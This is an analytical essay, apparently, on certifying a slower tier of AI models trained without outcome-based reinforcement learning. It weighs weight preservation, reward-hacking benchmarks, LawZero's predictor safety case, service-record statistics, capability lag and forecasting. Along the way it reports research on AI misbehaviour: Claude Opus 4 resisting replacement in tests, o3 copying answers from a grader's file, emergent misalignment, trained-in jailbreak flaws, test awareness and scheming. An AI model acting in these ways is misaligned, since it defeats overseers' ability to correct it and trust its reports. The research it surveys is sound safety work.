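When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, and users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice and reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. A chipmaker would often consider that many customers enough to justify a production run.

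In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had seen no other AI lab go so far, but noted that Anthropic still had to find a practical way to give people access to the models.

Anthropic kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying subscribers, and to software developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It made no similar promise for other models. Its reasons included the model's popularity and value to researchers, so this is not a precedent for keeping a model because of its safety evidence.

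Anthropic also gave a safety reason for handling retirement carefully. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 resorted to harmful behaviour to avoid replacement when the testers left it no other option. Chips do not pose this problem, because their behaviour does not change when a replacement is planned. If models without outcome-based training were less inclined to act this way, they would be easier to retire and safer to keep, but Anthropic's tests do not show whether they are.

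*On model weight preservation* raises the objection that a company should sometimes destroy weights. If a model turned out to be dangerously good at designing biological weapons, for example, criminals might steal the stored copy, or an AI system might smuggle it out. The objection is weaker for a tier that is supposed to stay below dangerous levels of ability, but it still applies, because a model that only predicts text could know a great deal about biology.

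A company's promise to supply a product for as long as the company exists also offers limited protection. IBM's role in the trusted foundry programme ended after 11 years, although IBM survived. A government that wanted a model to remain available could require its developer to deposit the weights, software and test results with an independent body. Publishing the weights would go further, because other companies could then run the model whatever its developer decided.

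Keeping an exact old version available is therefore much cheaper for AI than for hardware. The DoD's maximum investment in SkyWater, $170 million, would keep one model ready for about 200 years at $840,000 a year, not counting the cost of answering questions or adapting the software. Keeping the model useful costs more, because its knowledge becomes outdated in years, while an analog reactor control can do the same job for 40. The same $170 million would pay for only three training runs at $50 million each, and each new model would need its own safety evidence.

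## What could be certified about a model trained without reinforcement learning

The safety evidence needed to certify a model in a slower AI tier depends on what is being claimed about it. A *provenance claim* is that the model's developers used no outcome-based reinforcement learning. A *behavioural claim* is about measured behaviour, for example that the model cheats on fewer than 1 in 1,000 test tasks. A *structural claim* is that the training method produces a model with no goals of its own.

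| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who could inspect it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Training data, code, logs, and a saved copy of the model from each stage | Anyone, if the developer publishes them; otherwise an auditor with confidential access | The model may have learned bad behaviour from its data |
| Behavioural | Test results and records of use | Outside testers with access to the model | The model may behave differently outside the tests |
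| Structural | An argument about the training method, and proof that the developer followed it | Specialists who can see the training process | A premise of the argument may be false |

The case for a slower tier rests on the hope that a model trained without reinforcement learning will behave well. A certificate showing only how a model was trained could be accurate even if the model behaved badly, just as a "no added sugar" label can be accurate on unhealthy food.

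### Checking the training history

No established test can determine from a finished model's parameters whether its developers used reinforcement learning, so an inspector needs their records. The training history is easy to check for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute published the model at every stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve of these versions, from the raw pretrained model to those trained with reinforcement learning.

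Without such records, researchers go by a model's age. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment that needed models with no earlier outcome-based training. It used Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 because they belong to the last generation before DeepSeek released its R1 model and such training became standard.

An inspector would also have to decide what counts as outcome-based training. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common form of light tuning, developers train the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. This is light tuning when people choose the politer answer, but the same method trains the model on outcomes when a program marks whichever answer passed a test as "preferred".

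Text written by other models raises a similar problem. A model trained purely by prediction on a million solutions written by a reasoning model would learn to imitate a system that had been rewarded for results. Web text collected today also includes code and articles by agentic models, mostly unlabeled. A developer could avoid nearly all of it by using only text from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but the model would then know nothing about later events.

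### Before and after outcome-based training

Outcome-based training can teach a model to get a high score by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured this in 13 models. The models did jobs such as cleaning data or searching logs in a closed computer environment that contained shortcuts. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, but it instead copied the answers from a file meant for the grading program.

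The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. V3 then learned mostly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases (95% range 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%).

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
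| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

This is strong evidence that heavy outcome-based training is associated with more cheating, but it does not isolate the cause. The two DeepSeek models differ in all their training after pretraining, so some of V3's advantage may come from the examples it learned from. According to DeepSeek's own technical report, V3 was also trained with some reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated least of all, although its developer used reinforcement learning as one part of a longer process.

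In a more direct experiment, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon*) further trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests. They then gave it problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these problems, but only slightly on another set based on real software projects.

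Reinforcement learning and exploitable rewards usually come together, so a good experiment has to separate them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model can pass by quitting before the tests run or by hard-coding the expected answers. A control group gets the same training on a repaired version that it cannot cheat on. The paper repeats each condition four or five times because results vary between runs. It studies *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour begins to misbehave in unrelated ways. Teaching the model beforehand that such cheating was acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment.

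If exploitable rewards can spread bad behaviour, better rewards might spread good behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested this by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, it did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average, and significantly worse on three.

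In another run, the replacement conversations were all about health, yet the model's score for good behaviour still rose from 13.6% to 40% on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Both models had reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't compare either with a model that had none, but it does show that a certificate reading "no reinforcement learning" would exclude some training that makes models safer.

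The OLMo 3 results support the same conclusion for a different kind of harm. On one test, the raw pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests. Light tuning on examples cut the rate to 3.0%. DPO then raised it, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 3.9%. The other OLMo 3 branch, which learns to reason at length, ended at 7.6%. Reinforcement learning did little to worsen safety here, and light tuning had already produced most of the improvement.

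### Misbehaviour without reinforcement learning

A model can also learn to misbehave from its pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two choices. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.

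The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing text about AI before training, with a filter that flagged 9.3% of the data, lowered the rate to 31%. Keeping all the web text and adding invented stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the total, lowered it from 45% to 9%. None of these models was trained with reinforcement learning.

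A model picking at random between two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the 45% may partly reflect random choice. Random choice less easily explains the gap between 45% and 9%. A gap also remained after both models were tuned with identical examples and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model trained on the positive material chose it 9% of the time.

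The experiment also shows a problem with certifying provenance. Other AI models wrote the 15 million added documents, and at least one of them, OLMo 3 Think, had been trained with reinforcement learning. The model that behaved best could accurately be certified as trained without reinforcement learning, even though it learned its good behaviour partly from OLMo 3 Think's writing.

Imitation may explain some behaviour that seems to serve no purpose. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Breaking the rules doesn't help with the user's task, but people protect their friends, and a model trained on human writing may copy them.

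Raw pretrained models are also poor advisers. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measures how often a model's advice loses sight of the user's goal. For an OLMo 2 model, the rate was 35.2% after pretraining, 24.8% after training on examples and 9.6% after DPO. For high-stakes advice, a lightly tuned model therefore looks like a better candidate than a pure predictor, even though the structural argument for the pure predictor is stronger.

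### Why nobody can simply test for goals

Testing a finished model for dangerous goals, though simpler than examining its history, cannot work for every agent, according to a proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026). For any test that labels agents safe or unsafe, someone can write an agent that runs the test on itself and then acts dangerously if labeled safe and harmlessly if labeled unsafe, so the test mislabels it.

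The proof does not rule out approving particular systems. No method could judge every possible computer program either, but engineers approve flight software because they control how people write it. *Pandora's Toolbox* includes the reply that working out which agents a test can handle is the same problem again. That seems too strong for a program built to a restricted design, though it is closer to the truth for a language model, whose inner workings nobody designed. The alternative is to restrict the training method so tightly that it is unlikely to produce goals, as LawZero has tried to do.

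### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026 LawZero published its case for a "disinterested" predictor, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no stake in the answer. The predictor aims to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting without favouring any answer and taking all the data into account. Before release, a separate *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with staying silent, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

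Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm above a limit that the designers set. Their argument that training will almost never produce one has six main premises:

1. The training data attribute each claim to its source. The paper specifies what this relabelling must achieve but does not supply a finished method.
2. At least one explanation of the world that the system can express is correct. The authors find this plausible because their system can express any theory that people can write in words, mathematics or computer code.
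3. Training never selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions by how well each did in use. They may record what happened and use it as data for a later predictor.
4. Dangerous predictors are rare. Among randomly initialised predictors with the same training error, only a tiny share would make the particular pattern of mistakes that leads to the harm.
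5. Training does not seek out that tiny share, because nothing in the training signal points towards it.
6. An ideal predictor, one that had reached the target exactly, would be safe behind the guardrail.

The theorem itself is short. Call the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error R, and the most that training can multiply this share C. Then, at any point in training,

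P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If one in a billion predictors at each level of training error is dangerous, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million. The proof groups predictors by training error, applies the 1,000-fold limit within each group, and averages over the groups.

Everything therefore depends on R and C, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly in practice. It gives an example of why R should be small. Suppose a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments for each. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

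The theorem does not assume independence, but the example does, and nuclear engineers would recognise the danger. If a single flaw, such as a mistaken idea of what counts as psychological harm, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. The case does not cover an honest mistake of this kind if it comes from poor data, but the predictor would be just as dangerous.

Researchers could test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding several would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to certify from a model's behaviour that its training ignored consequences, so an inspector would need the code and the records.

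### What the case leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, lists what the case does not cover: deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agentic systems built on the predictor. On the last point, the paper's abstract also states that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

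Turning the predictor into an agent would take little work. A short program could list possible trades, use the predictor to estimate which is most likely to make money, make that trade and repeat. The predictor would still only estimate probabilities, but the whole system would act to make money. Bengio eventually wants to build agents on the predictor, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. LawZero responds that any such program must choose by explicit rules that people can audit, and that the guardrail must check each action.

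*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* treats the absence of surrounding software as a weak point, because it is a governance commitment rather than a property of the model, and no theorem about training can stop somebody from adding a program later. This seems right, and certified industries already deal with the same problem. The FAA approves a complete aircraft, so an airline that connects a new device to the flight computer needs a new approval. A certificate for a predictor would similarly have to cover the software around it, and would lapse if somebody changed that software.

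The same critic attacks an earlier theorem by Bengio and others, which bounded the probability of harm only if the system's set of possible theories included the true one. Nobody can check that condition without already knowing that the system understands the world well enough. The 2026 case keeps the condition as its second premise. It also measures danger by the ideal reasoner's estimates instead of by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, even a perfect predictor would miss it and would still qualify as safe under the theorem.

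Forecasts can also change the events they predict. If a trusted system put a bank's chance of failing at 90%, depositors would withdraw their money and the bank might fail, whereas at 5% they would stay and it might survive. Both forecasts could be accurate, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to bring about whichever outcome was easier to predict. LawZero's solution is to have the predictor estimate, during training, what would happen if it gave a certain answer, and to use audited rules to choose among the answers that would come true. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that making these estimates accurate is an open problem.

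*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two broader objections. The first is that the predictor, if asked how to cure cancer, might truthfully answer that the best way is to build an agent and let it work on the problem. The second is that a system cannot learn what causes what just by observing, and needs to act and see what happens. One reader replied that human writing already contains much causal knowledge, and that a system can usually trust people's descriptions of causes. The author answered that this would make the system an index of existing knowledge. That might be enough for the slower tier, since human scientists could run the experiments and add the results to the next training set.

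A last objection is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally. LawZero's predictor has to reason through explicit statements and assign each a probability, so a false conclusion would normally show up as an inconsistency. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. Bengio and colleagues make a weaker claim in the paper, accepting that knowledge the predictor cannot put into words might stay hidden.

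None of this applies to an ordinary chatbot built without outcome-based training, because the chatbot starts from a pretrained language model and LawZero's predictor does not. LawZero has raised about $35 million, according to Wiblin, who says training at full scale from scratch would be expensive. The models that could fill a slower tier today therefore have no structural safety case.

LawZero also wrote its own safety case, as developers usually do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, warns that confirmation bias and conflicts of interest can weaken such documents. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its models could not scheme (secretly work against their developers) and found new concerns that materially affected the argument's scope. Aviation regulators also let manufacturers' employees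 do much of the checking, but under rules the regulators wrote.

### A billion clean answers

A certificate could instead be based on a service record. If a model answers a billion questions without a failure, then by the rule of three its failure rate is below 3 in a billion with 95% confidence. A million users asking three questions a day would produce this record in about 11 months, but 10,000 users would need 91 years. The count starts again with each new model.

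That figure holds only if people notice every failure. If they noticed one bad answer in 100, the same clean record would show only that the true rate is below 3 in 10 million. If the failure is successful deception, they might notice none, and the record would put no upper limit on the true rate.

The bound also assumes that future questions resemble past ones. Suppose a particular wording makes the model ignore its restrictions, and ordinary users happen on it once in 10 billion questions. There would then be a 90% chance of seeing no failure in a billion questions. Once an attacker finds and publishes the wording, thousands of people can trigger the failure whenever they like. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, just as every channel of a digital reactor protection system has the same bug.

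Khursheed and colleagues trained this kind of flaw into gpt-oss-20b by rewarding it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalising it for answering the plain versions. After 60 training steps, it gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of the rewritten requests, up from 8%. Its answers to plain requests barely changed, so someone who tested only those would have seen almost nothing wrong.

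A model that behaves well only while misbehaviour would not benefit it is even harder to detect. Such a model would answer every ordinary question well, as would a safe one. If there is a 1% chance that a model is of this kind, a billion good answers to ordinary questions therefore leave the chance at 1%. By contrast, a model that failed at random on one question in a million would almost certainly fail at least once in a billion.

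A clean record strengthened Rushby's argument for aircraft software, but it doesn't help here, because the flawed model fails only when circumstances change. The 1% chance that the model is flawed stays the same, and only evidence about the training can reduce it. The product C × R in LawZero's theorem is meant to be that evidence, but nobody has measured it, just as nobody has measured Rushby's 1 in 100.

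A related weakness of laboratory tests is that models may recognise them. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares a pretrained OLMo 3 model with its fully trained version on 20 requests under different framings. Training raised the refusal rate by 33.6 percentage points when the prompt mentioned an internal safety evaluation, but by only 18.6 points when it described real use. A tester who mentioned the evaluation would have measured almost twice the improvement found with the real-use prompt. The study is small, and the fully trained model had both light tuning and reinforcement learning, so either could be the cause.

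Some evidence suggests that light tuning is enough to make a model seem aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AI judge's scores for how aware OLMo 3 models seemed of being tested. Scores were mostly zero for the pretrained models and often close to 98 out of 100 for the later stages, including the one that had only learned from examples. But the judge scored many of the same responses zero on a coarser scale, so the measurement is doubtful.

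### No detailed requirements to test against

Nobody writes requirements for a language model in the detail that Level A aircraft software needs. The nearest equivalent is a set of principles, such as the one Khursheed and colleagues used, which prohibited the model from helping anyone cause serious harm. An engineer would refine that rule until it specified which requests to refuse, but here the interpretation was left to the model. After training that rewarded harmful answers, 92% of the model's harmful answers followed written reasoning that the rules did not apply, in one case because a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon".

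More detailed principles would help, but they could not cover every question people might ask an adviser. Regulators can write requirements for narrower jobs, as they do for medical devices. If a forecasting model rates 1,000 independent events as 80% likely, about 800 should happen, and a count below 775 or above 825 would suggest that its probabilities are off. An inspector could repeat this check every year without knowing how the developer trained the model. Advice has no such test, because nobody can see what would have happened if a patient or company had taken different advice.

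## How far such a model would lag and which tasks could bear it

A certificate for a slower model would cover its safety but not its ability. The model would lack the abilities it could have gained from outcome-based reinforcement learning, and this gap would be large in mathematics and much smaller in some other fields.

### What reinforcement learning added

OpenAI's recent models come close to a controlled experiment. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's gains over 18 months therefore came from later training alone.

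OpenAI's GDPval test gives an idea of how large those gains are. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return. GPT-4o's work was as good or better about 12% of the time, compared with 34% for o3, 39% for GPT-5 and 71% for GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the later training also included examples and feedback from paid experts. Kourabi and Patel add that Anthropic, xAI and Google gained significantly from more pretraining, so a tier without reinforcement learning could still improve.

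GPT-4.5, the closest precedent for the tier, came out in February 2025, four weeks after o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model. OpenAI published these scores at its launch:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| General knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1% | 81.1% |
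| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6% | 10.8% |

The gap was very large in mathematics and small in science, and GPT-4.5 was ahead on the last two tests. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests this is because reinforcement learning teaches a narrow task in great depth, while pretraining covers every subject people write about. For example, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning played Go better than any human but could not play tic-tac-toe.

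Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also fit this explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR asked leading models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A slower model would probably lag least in work like this, where success is hard to check, which includes much high-stakes advice.

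### How much computing it takes

Reinforcement learning at first produced these gains with little additional computing. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, supposes that it used 1% as much computing as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. That tenfold increase would have raised the total computing used for training by only about 9%.

The share of computing used for training after pretraining now varies widely between companies. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Kourabi and Patel estimate that all training after pretraining used about 5% as much computing as pretraining at the Chinese developer Qwen, and probably less for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

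Reinforcement learning's share of the cost is probably higher than its share of the computation, because chips spend more time idle during it. If chips ran half as efficiently as in pretraining, reinforcement learning would take up two thirds of the training budget for a model like Grok 4.

A model trained without reinforcement learning would still be expensive to develop. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 10% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models took most of the rest. At those ratios, a $50 million final run implies roughly $220–520 million of spending on research computing. The tier's developers could save some of that by copying methods others have tested.

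### Will the lead keep growing?

Ord thinks reinforcement learning is running out of gains that take little compute. He starts from two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

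He then compares this with pretraining, which grew about 100-fold at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Other researchers estimate that matching one such step through longer reasoning takes about 1,000 times more computing per answer. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer reasoning does, so matching the step that way would take a million times more computing.

Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were affordable while it was a tiny part of training. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total cost from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord estimates that the industry has already had a millionfold increase for at most double the training cost, and that a second is not feasible.

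Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's evidence is thin, because he read the slopes off a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed most of the numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as fast with added computing power as an older one, although the study was done at a much smaller scale than o1.

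Epoch AI also disputes how long extended reasoning will stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost.

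If Ord is right, reasoning models' lead should stop widening, and a slower tier could stay a steady distance behind. An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, similarly forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. By November 2026 the slowdown had not yet appeared on tasks that software can check, where METR was still reporting exponential growth.

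According to Epoch AI's reply, models are rapidly improving at problems they solve in a single step, without writing out any reasoning, and reinforcement learning does not seem to be the cause. This favours the slower tier, but nobody can read such reasoning, which is why the critic of the 2024 essay wanted to avoid it.

### Turning months into capability

METR measures a model's *time horizon*. It finds the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. If this length doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of

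2^(L/d)

Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the length of task that AI models can do. At that rate, the leading model could do tasks 2³ = 8 times as long as those of a model 12 months behind, and 2⁶ = 64 times as long as those of a model 24 months behind. If the leading model could do a 40-hour task, the model 12 months behind could do a 5-hour task, and the model 24 months behind could do a task of about 38 minutes.

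The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (ten times a year, *METR Time Horizons*) | 10 | 100 |
| 4 months (Newsroom America) | 8 | 64 |
| 4.8 months (*WeirdML Time Horizons*) | 5.7 | 32 |
| 7 months (METR's older estimate) | 3.3 | 11 |

The WeirdML figure comes from a separate set of unusual machine-learning tasks, on which the time horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

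The same data give a rough idea of how much the first reasoning models added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 1.9 hours in June 2024, and o1-preview managed 6.2 hours three months later. The usual trend would have raised 1.9 hours to about 2.9 by then, so o1-preview was about five months ahead of the trend. GPT-4.5 is now 21 months old. If it also started about five months behind, a tier that relied on it today would be about 26 months behind, which is a factor of about 90 at the four-month doubling time. A newly pretrained model would lag less.

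These factors are rough. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Over two years, a 10% change in the doubling time would turn the factor of 64 into as little as 44 or as much as 102. Comparisons between two individual models are even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 5 to 12 hours between two Claude models released 2.5 months apart, but the 95% range for the second model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

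Real work also differs from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Horizons inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A year's lag therefore probably shortens horizons in everyday work by less than a factor of eight.

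The hundredfold speed gap between Perseverance's main computers and its phone chip took 17 years to open, counting from the chips' release in 1997 and 2014. If the length of tasks that language models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow a hundredfold in 27 months, though speed and task length aren't equivalent measures. The rover's old computers still cope because monitoring temperature and power is no harder than it was in 1997. Whether a slower model could cope would therefore depend mostly on whether its task gets harder while the model stays the same.

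### Tasks that stay the same

A reactor trip is the clearest example, because a faster computer elsewhere in the world doesn't change the pressure limit.

Screening abstracts for a medical literature review is similar, since researchers often check thousands of them against fixed criteria. *Development of Prompt Templates for Large Language Model–Driven Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Cao et al., 2025) tested an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which predates reasoning models. With carefully written instructions, the model kept about 98% of the relevant abstracts and rejected about 85% of the others. If 200 of 10,000 abstracts were relevant, the researchers would have to read about 1,650 and would miss about five.

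A stronger model might miss fewer relevant papers when screening abstracts for a review, but the old one would screen them as well in 2030 as in 2024 if the abstracts kept the same form. Other parts of a review are less stable. New papers use methods that the model has never seen, and someone could use a stronger model to write fraudulent papers that pass the screening.

The cost of a given task also falls over time. At Epoch AI's fastest rate of decline, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. The slower tier would get only part of that saving, because one of the main ways to make a small model as good as an older large one is to train it on a leading model's written reasoning, which a strict provenance rule would exclude.

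### Advice when rivals have better advice

Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets that pay $1 if a certain candidate wins. Its model puts the chance at 60%, so it charges 60 cents. If everyone else is equally well informed, it breaks even on average. Once a customer has a better model that correctly puts the chance at 70%, the customer buys every ticket and gains an average of 10 cents on each. The bookmaker now loses money, even though its model is as accurate as before.

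Advice on investments, negotiations, lawsuits and bids for contracts works the same way. GDPval scores suggest how fast the standard can rise. A consultancy that relied on GPT-4o would have matched a professional's work about one time in eight, while a rival using GPT-5.2, about 19 months newer, would have done so seven times in ten.

The loss is smaller when only part of the advice is competitive. A patient deciding whether to have an operation is not competing with anyone. An older model may still miss a treatment that a better one would find, but that loss does not grow when other people upgrade.

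### Defending against a stronger system

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder networks. For the hardest, Zero Energy, its engineers followed many recommended security practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. The design had also passed a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

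Building it took five months, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results, published on 1 December, were:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs support a success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

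The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. But a defender should not expect those differences to last long. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven months after the April result. At a four-month doubling time, ability would grow only by a factor of 3.4 in seven months. But a modest difference in ability can separate a model that never gets in from one that always does, because the defence has a fixed difficulty that the attacker either exceeds or doesn't. A company that relied on a two-year-old model to find its own weaknesses would leave the ones the model missed for attackers to find.

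Judging a stronger model's work can also be adversarial if that model has something to hide. The slower tier could still help where checking the work doesn't require matching the stronger model's ability, as with a machine-written proof.

### Forecasting

Forecasting includes all of these situations. A hospital predicting next week's admissions faces a fairly stable task, a trader competes with other forecasters, and a government may face an opponent who tries to mislead its models.

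A forecaster should be *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events happen. It should also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, since a forecaster that always gives the long-run average can be calibrated but useless. The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

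Pretraining is good for calibration, and light tuning can harm it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on exam questions. The two differed by an average of 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 after tuning, though the exam scores barely changed.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on predicting future events. In October 2025 the best model was GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, ahead of reasoning models. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, did better, scoring 0.081. This is the best evidence that a model without outcome-based training can lead at one of the tier's intended jobs. The evidence is weaker because some entries were given the current market price for questions that people were betting on, and a model that mostly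 repeats the price will do well.

The institute found that the best models' forecasting scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so a one-year lag would worsen a model's score by about 0.016 and a two-year lag by about 0.032. This is a gentler decline than the factors of 8 and 64 for long tasks, partly because chance limits how well anyone can forecast. From the same trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. A tier one year behind would do so about a year later.

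Poor calibration raises the Brier score by the average squared gap between confidence and reality, so its effect can be compared directly with the lag. If the 7.4-point gap carried over to forecasts, it would add at least 0.074² ≈ 0.0055, or about four months of progress. Developers can correct much of this without retraining the model. If events given a 90% probability happen 80% of the time, a small program can change each 90% to 80%. This correction uses outcomes, so an inspector would have to decide whether the certificate allows it.

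The tier's advantage in forecasting may not last. The gains in *Do Your Own Research* suggest that reinforcement learning suits forecasting better than most tasks that require judgment, because a model can learn from thousands of past questions whose answers are known.

### Checking a stronger agent

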